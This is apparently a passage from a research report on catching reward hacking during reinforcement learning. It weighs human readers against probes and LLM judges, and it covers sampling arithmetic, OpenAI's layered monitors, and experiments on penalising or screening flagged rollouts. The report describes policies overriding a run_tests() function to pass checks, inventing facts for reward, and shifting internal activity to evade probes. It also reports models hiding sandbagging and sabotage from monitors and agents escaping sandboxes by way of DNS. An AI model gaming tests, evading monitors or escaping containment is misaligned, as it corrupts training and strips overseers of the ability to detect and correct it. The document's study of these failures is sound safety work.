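The effort score needs many short extra answers instead. With ten cut-off points and five answers at each, a million rollouts would require 50 million answers, and the environment has to score each one. Scoring takes little compute for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but could take a lot if it means running a large test suite.

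Monitoring activations is much faster. It adds 8 milliseconds per rollout, or about 2.2 hours for a million rollouts. Jiang and colleagues measured this on short programs, with at most 600 new tokens per turn, so a long agent session would take more time. The figure also excludes labelling the training data.

The gradient method requires a person to read 32 examples each time it sorts a set of responses into two clusters. At ten minutes per example, the reading takes a little over five hours, regardless of the size of the set.

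None of these estimates includes the time people spend checking flagged rollouts, and a false-positive rate of 2.2% would produce about 22,000 false alarms in a million clean rollouts.

### People and monitors compared

Consistency is one of the few measures available for both people and monitors on the same dataset. The engineers who checked the TRACE sessions agreed with a κ of 0.776 on whether a session contained reward hacking. Repeated runs of the same model agreed with a κ of 0.795 on average. Agreement between runs of one model should be easier to reach than agreement between different people, so monitors have no clear advantage here.

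In the table, "measured" means that a study or developer recorded the result, though sometimes on a different task from reviewing training rollouts.

| | People | Automated monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Measured: at most a few thousand transcripts in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview | Measured: several hundred thousand rollouts in one Anthropic review. Not measured: complete coverage of a large run |
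| Cost of a million rollouts | Not measured: 167,000 hours, or $8.3 million at an assumed wage | Not measured: $5,000 to $100,000 for input at assumed prices |
| Consistency | Measured: κ of 0.776 between engineers on TRACE; α of 0.897 between readers who knew the exploit in CHERRL | Measured: κ of 0.795 between runs of the same model on TRACE. Fixed rules always repeat their result |
| Speed | Not measured: about ten minutes per rollout, from a practitioner's estimate | Measured: 8 milliseconds for an activation monitor on short programs. Not measured: reading time for an LLM judge on long rollouts |
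| Unfamiliar exploits | Measured: three of four teams found a hidden objective, with help from training data and other tools. Not measured: success from reading rollouts alone | Measured: an agent found all six planted exploits in CHERRL and a fixed monitor found three; a trained detector improved on five unseen datasets and got worse on a sixth |

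## Using human reading and automated monitors together

In a two-stage review, an automated monitor first scans the whole run. People then read a sample of the rollouts it flagged to check which ones contain real exploits. They also read a random sample of the rollouts it passed to look for exploits it missed.

Shuffling the two samples together and hiding the monitor's verdicts makes sense, because readers who can see an automatic label may simply confirm it. The team can also add some rollouts with known exploits. If readers recognise 35 of 50, their detection rate for exploits of that kind is about 70%.

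### One run of a million rollouts

Suppose a run produces a million rollouts and 0.05% of them contain an exploit, the order of magnitude Anthropic reported for one behaviour in Mythos Preview's training. Suppose also that the monitor detects 90% of the exploits and has a false-positive rate of 2.2%, the lowest of any model in the *RH-Detect* tests.

| | With an exploit | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
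| Flagged | 450 | 21,989 | 22,439 |
| Passed | 50 | 977,511 | 977,561 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2% of the flagged rollouts contain an exploit, but that is 40 times the rate among all rollouts. A reader who never misses an exploit would need to read about 148 randomly chosen flagged rollouts for a 95% chance of finding one. At fifty rollouts a day, that would take three working days, compared with 120 if the reader sampled from all rollouts.

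The advantage over random reading depends on only two numbers:

advantage = monitor's detection rate / share of all rollouts it flags

Here that is 0.9 / 0.0224, or about 40. All of the inputs are assumptions, and the detection rate may be too high for agent training. The better monitors reached a rate of roughly two thirds on tool-use transcripts, which would reduce the advantage to about 30. The false-positive rate matters more, since the advantage would fall to about 9 if that rate were 10%.

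Reading a sample of the flags also gives a rough count of the real exploits among them. If people read 300 flags and confirm six, the 95% interval for the share that are real exploits runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the 22,439 flags might include roughly 170 to 970 exploits.

### Looking for what the monitor missed

The 50 missed exploits are much harder to find. They make up about one in 20,000 of the passed rollouts, so a reader would have to spend more than four years reading about 58,600 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

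A smaller sample can still reveal that a monitor misses many exploits, but it can't show that the monitor is good. The table uses the rule of three to give the worst case consistent with finding no exploits in a sample, if the monitor has correctly flagged 450 exploits.

| Clean reads of passed rollouts | Days at fifty a day | Exploits the monitor could have missed | Lowest detection rate still plausible |
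|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 9,800 | 4% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 980 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 290 | 61% |
| 58,600 | 1,172 | 50 | 90% |

Lawyers run a similar check when they use software to sort documents before a trial. In what they call an elusion test, they read a random sample of the documents that the software rejected. They then estimate recall, their term for the detection rate:

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + share relevant in the sample × number rejected)

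The test is more practical when relevant documents are common. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are relevant, and the software finds 8,000 of them and rejects 980,000 documents. About one in 490 rejected documents is then relevant, so reading 1,470 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same arithmetic applies to rollouts, but when exploits are rare, the test requires reading many more rollouts.

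Readers can improve their odds by concentrating on high-reward rollouts that the monitor passed. If all 50 missed exploits were in the top-scoring tenth, about 5,860 reads would be enough, which would still take 117 days. Readers could also start with rollouts that the monitor nearly flagged. If half of the missed exploits were among the 20,000 passed rollouts with the highest suspicion scores, about 2,400 reads would be enough. But a monitor may give a low suspicion score to an exploit it doesn't recognize, so readers should still choose some rollouts at random.

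By planting known exploits, a team can test the monitor without reading thousands of clean rollouts. If the monitor flags 270 of 300 planted examples, its detection rate for those exploits is probably between 86% and 93%. This result applies only to the kinds of exploit that the team thought to plant.

### OpenAI's layers of monitors

Developers can use a second monitor to reduce the number of flags that people have to read. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the false alarms in the example and keeps 90% of the real exploits. About 1,500 flags would remain, of which 27% would be real, and people could read them all in 30 days. However, the second monitor would also dismiss 45 real exploits that the first had flagged.

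OpenAI described a system of this kind on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes first screen the model's internal activity, and a language model reviews whatever they flag. An investigating agent examines the suspicious cases, and can run code and read an agent's earlier transcripts. The Spanish-language news site Diario TI reports that, in sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network records before any alert goes to a person.

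OpenAI also has the reviewing model check a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, because it doesn't yet know whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In the example, 5% of the unflagged rollouts would be about 48,900, with a 92% chance of including at least one of the 50 missed exploits. At the prices assumed earlier, a model could read them for between $240 and $4,900. But the reviewing model may miss the same kinds of exploits as the first monitor, so this doesn't fully replace having people read a sample. For its largest reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI skips the probes and has the reviewing model check all activity.

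Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that likely violations of critical security boundaries go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule would be unworkable with the raw flags in the example, because 22,000 false alarms over a 30-day run would mean about one every two minutes. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

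OpenAI tested the system by replaying the Hugging Face incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents in the original incident broke into Hugging Face. According to Diario TI, nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. In a real case in September, a model in training reached the internet through DNS queries. The monitors caught it in 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Both cases involved agents that left a sandbox, so they are weaker evidence of how well the monitors catch exploits that stay within a task, such as code written to fit the tests.

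### After a find

Once people have confirmed an exploit, developers can repair the environment, penalise the rollouts that contain the exploit, or drop those rollouts from training. Repair is usually best if the weakness in the environment is clear. Penalising or dropping rollouts is useful when developers can't find the weakness or can't fix it without changing the task.

Training produces too many rollouts for people to decide which ones to penalise or drop. A small experiment with 256 rollouts per step and 400 steps produces 102,400, which would take one person about eight years to read. An automated monitor has to make these decisions instead, and its mistakes affect what the policy learns.

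### Penalising or dropping flagged rollouts

Wong and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the policy defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests. Without a monitor, the policy learned this exploit in all ten runs.

A rollout earns 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3.0 for passing the tests. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and each flag costs 3.0. The average rewards are then:

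exploit: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3.0 × solve rate − 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.2 + 3.0 × solve rate

The policy solved about 35% of problems at the stage when hacking usually began, so an honest attempt was worth about 1.25, more than a hack. If it solved only 20%, as it did at the start of training, the two would be worth the same. With a monitor that is right 70% of the time, a hack would be worth more unless the policy solved more than 60% of problems. The penalty therefore has to suit both the task's difficulty and the monitor's accuracy.

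Easier problems made reward hacking less common and delayed it, even without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues used a dataset where the model started with a 49% solve rate, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

The team simulated monitors of known accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated monitors worked as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. The policy can't learn a pattern from random errors, but a real monitor tends to keep missing the same kinds of exploit. So when people find missed exploits among the passed rollouts, they have reason to record what the exploits have in common as well as how many there are.

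The evidence on dropping rollouts, which Wong and colleagues call screening, is mixed. In their first experiments, in 2025, screening and penalties both worked when the monitor was perfect. Penalties kept reward hacking near zero, while screening left a rate of 0.9%. Screening removed every successful hack but didn't discourage failed attempts, which kept increasing. With less accurate monitors, penalties suppressed more hacking but harmed the policy's programming ability more. Reward hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. In one of the screening runs, the monitor dropped more than half of each batch, which gave the few hacks it missed more influence over training.

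Each setting had only three runs, so these differences are tentative. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on this work, reports that the best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in reward hacking, but that results varied between runs.

The 2026 experiments, with ten runs per setting, give a stronger reason to use screening with probes. When the team penalised rollouts that a probe flagged, the policy's internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Screening prevented this shift completely, although policies still learned hacks that the probe had failed to detect from the start. Screening did not help when the monitor was an LLM judge.

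Stronger penalties generally suppressed more hacking, but they could also ruin the policy. With the heaviest penalties, which rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a policy that gave only wrong answers. Light penalties failed because the exploit still earned more reward than the penalty took away. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, also found that training against a monitor can teach a policy to hide reward hacking instead of giving it up.

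Readers can help here by supplying confirmed examples of hacking. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on outputs from three runs in which the policy had learned the exploit. It suppressed hacking when they repeated those runs and in seven other runs. But in those seven, the policy's internal activity shifted about as much as it had with the original probe, so the new probe might not stay reliable for long.

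A monitor may also be poor at recognising the form an exploit takes during training. In a task where the model wrote biographies and gained reward by inventing facts, a probe caught 68% of hacks in the probe's own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as reward hacking spread. Training with a stronger judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems did suppress this exploit, reducing its rate by 86 percentage points compared with unmonitored training. Reading rollouts at intervals could show when a monitor has become less accurate and needs such changes.

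*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example solutions, some of which contained hacks, and then with reinforcement learning. Removing the hacks from the examples kept reward hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning held it below 20% and let real performance recover. Both methods relied on knowing which rollouts were hacks, which developers rarely know for real tasks. Still, the result suggests that people should read rollouts before a developer reuses them to train another model.

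Wong and colleagues caution that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring can't replace careful environment design. They tested one small model on loopholes they already understood.

### Does reading stay informative?

The main argument for keeping some human reading separate from training is that the policy gains nothing by misleading readers whose judgments don't affect the reward. In 2025, *CoT Monitoring* described manual monitoring as the only general strategy so far for dealing with reward hacking, but one unlikely to scale as models' outputs became more complex.

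A reviewer kept out of the reward may still lose accuracy during training. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30–34%, although the policy had never trained against them. The estimates are uncertain, and stronger judges might have lost less accuracy, but the result suggests that an independent reviewer can become less accurate if it has the same weaknesses as the monitor. People may have different weaknesses from language models, in which case reading would remain useful, but the team didn't test human readers.

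Repairing loopholes creates another problem. Suppose a set of environments has 20 loopholes and a team of readers can recognise 14 of them. After the team has found and repaired all 14, the environments are much better, but the team can't recognise any of the remaining six. Its detection rate has dropped from 70% to zero, so every further sample will look clean. The policy may also start to exploit the remaining loopholes because the easier ones no longer work.

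Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that selecting against the reward hacking people observe may push a model towards forms that are more likely to escape detection. None of the experiments described so far tested this with human readers who repeatedly repaired environments. The closest evidence is that screening left policies free to learn the hacks a probe missed. In another testbed, policies went back to honest work for a time, then resumed reward hacking by qualitatively different methods when honest work earned little reward.

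Researchers could test the objection by planting many different exploits and asking readers to find and repair them over several rounds of training. After each round, a program with a list of the planted exploits would count those still in use. The experiment would mainly compare teams that stay the same with teams that bring in new readers. Until somebody runs it, a developer could bring in new readers after each round of repairs.

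### How far to trust the written reasoning

Readers often rely on a policy's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to tell an exploit from an honest mistake. This works best if the graders that assign reward never see the reasoning. If they do, the policy may learn to write reasoning that they score highly.

Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, according to Redwood Research. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. By one author's estimate, Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main reason.

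Manual reading could have caught the larger error. Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. Because the error affected 8% of episodes, those samples would almost certainly have included an example, and anyone who knew that the graders shouldn't see the reasoning would have recognised it. The chance of finding an example of the earlier error this way would have been less than 1%. Developers can look for such errors automatically by changing only the reasoning in a rollout and checking whether its reward changes.

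OpenAI later found a similar mistake in some of its own training, using a system it had built to detect such exposure. It concluded that the effect on its models was probably small, because it saw no measurable change in the grader's scores or in how much the models' reasoning revealed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but points out that these averages could hide a rare effect.

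For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. Suppose the policy mentioned a misaligned goal in one out of every 1,000 of these and always received a lower reward for it. Those 15 rollouts in a million would be too few to move the averages, but the policy might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood puts the probability of this kind of outcome at perhaps 3%. If it did happen, people who read later rollouts would find no mention of the goal and might wrongly take this as a good sign.

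OpenAI reported a broader decline in the value of reasoning for monitoring with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) states that Astra has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could hide that it was deliberately underperforming, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without being detected. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The company says that keeping reasoning useful for monitoring is a core research goal, but that it also needs auditing methods that don't depend on reasoning.

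Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said he was deeply worried by the trend. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described measuring, both during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

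A statement in the reasoning such as "I'll overwrite the tests" is still strong evidence of reward hacking, but the absence of one is weak evidence of honesty. Checking the submitted work and the tool calls takes longer than searching the reasoning for an admission, so a reader will cover fewer rollouts in a day.

The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. It will assess several claims, including that monitors could detect any reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers' intentions. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.
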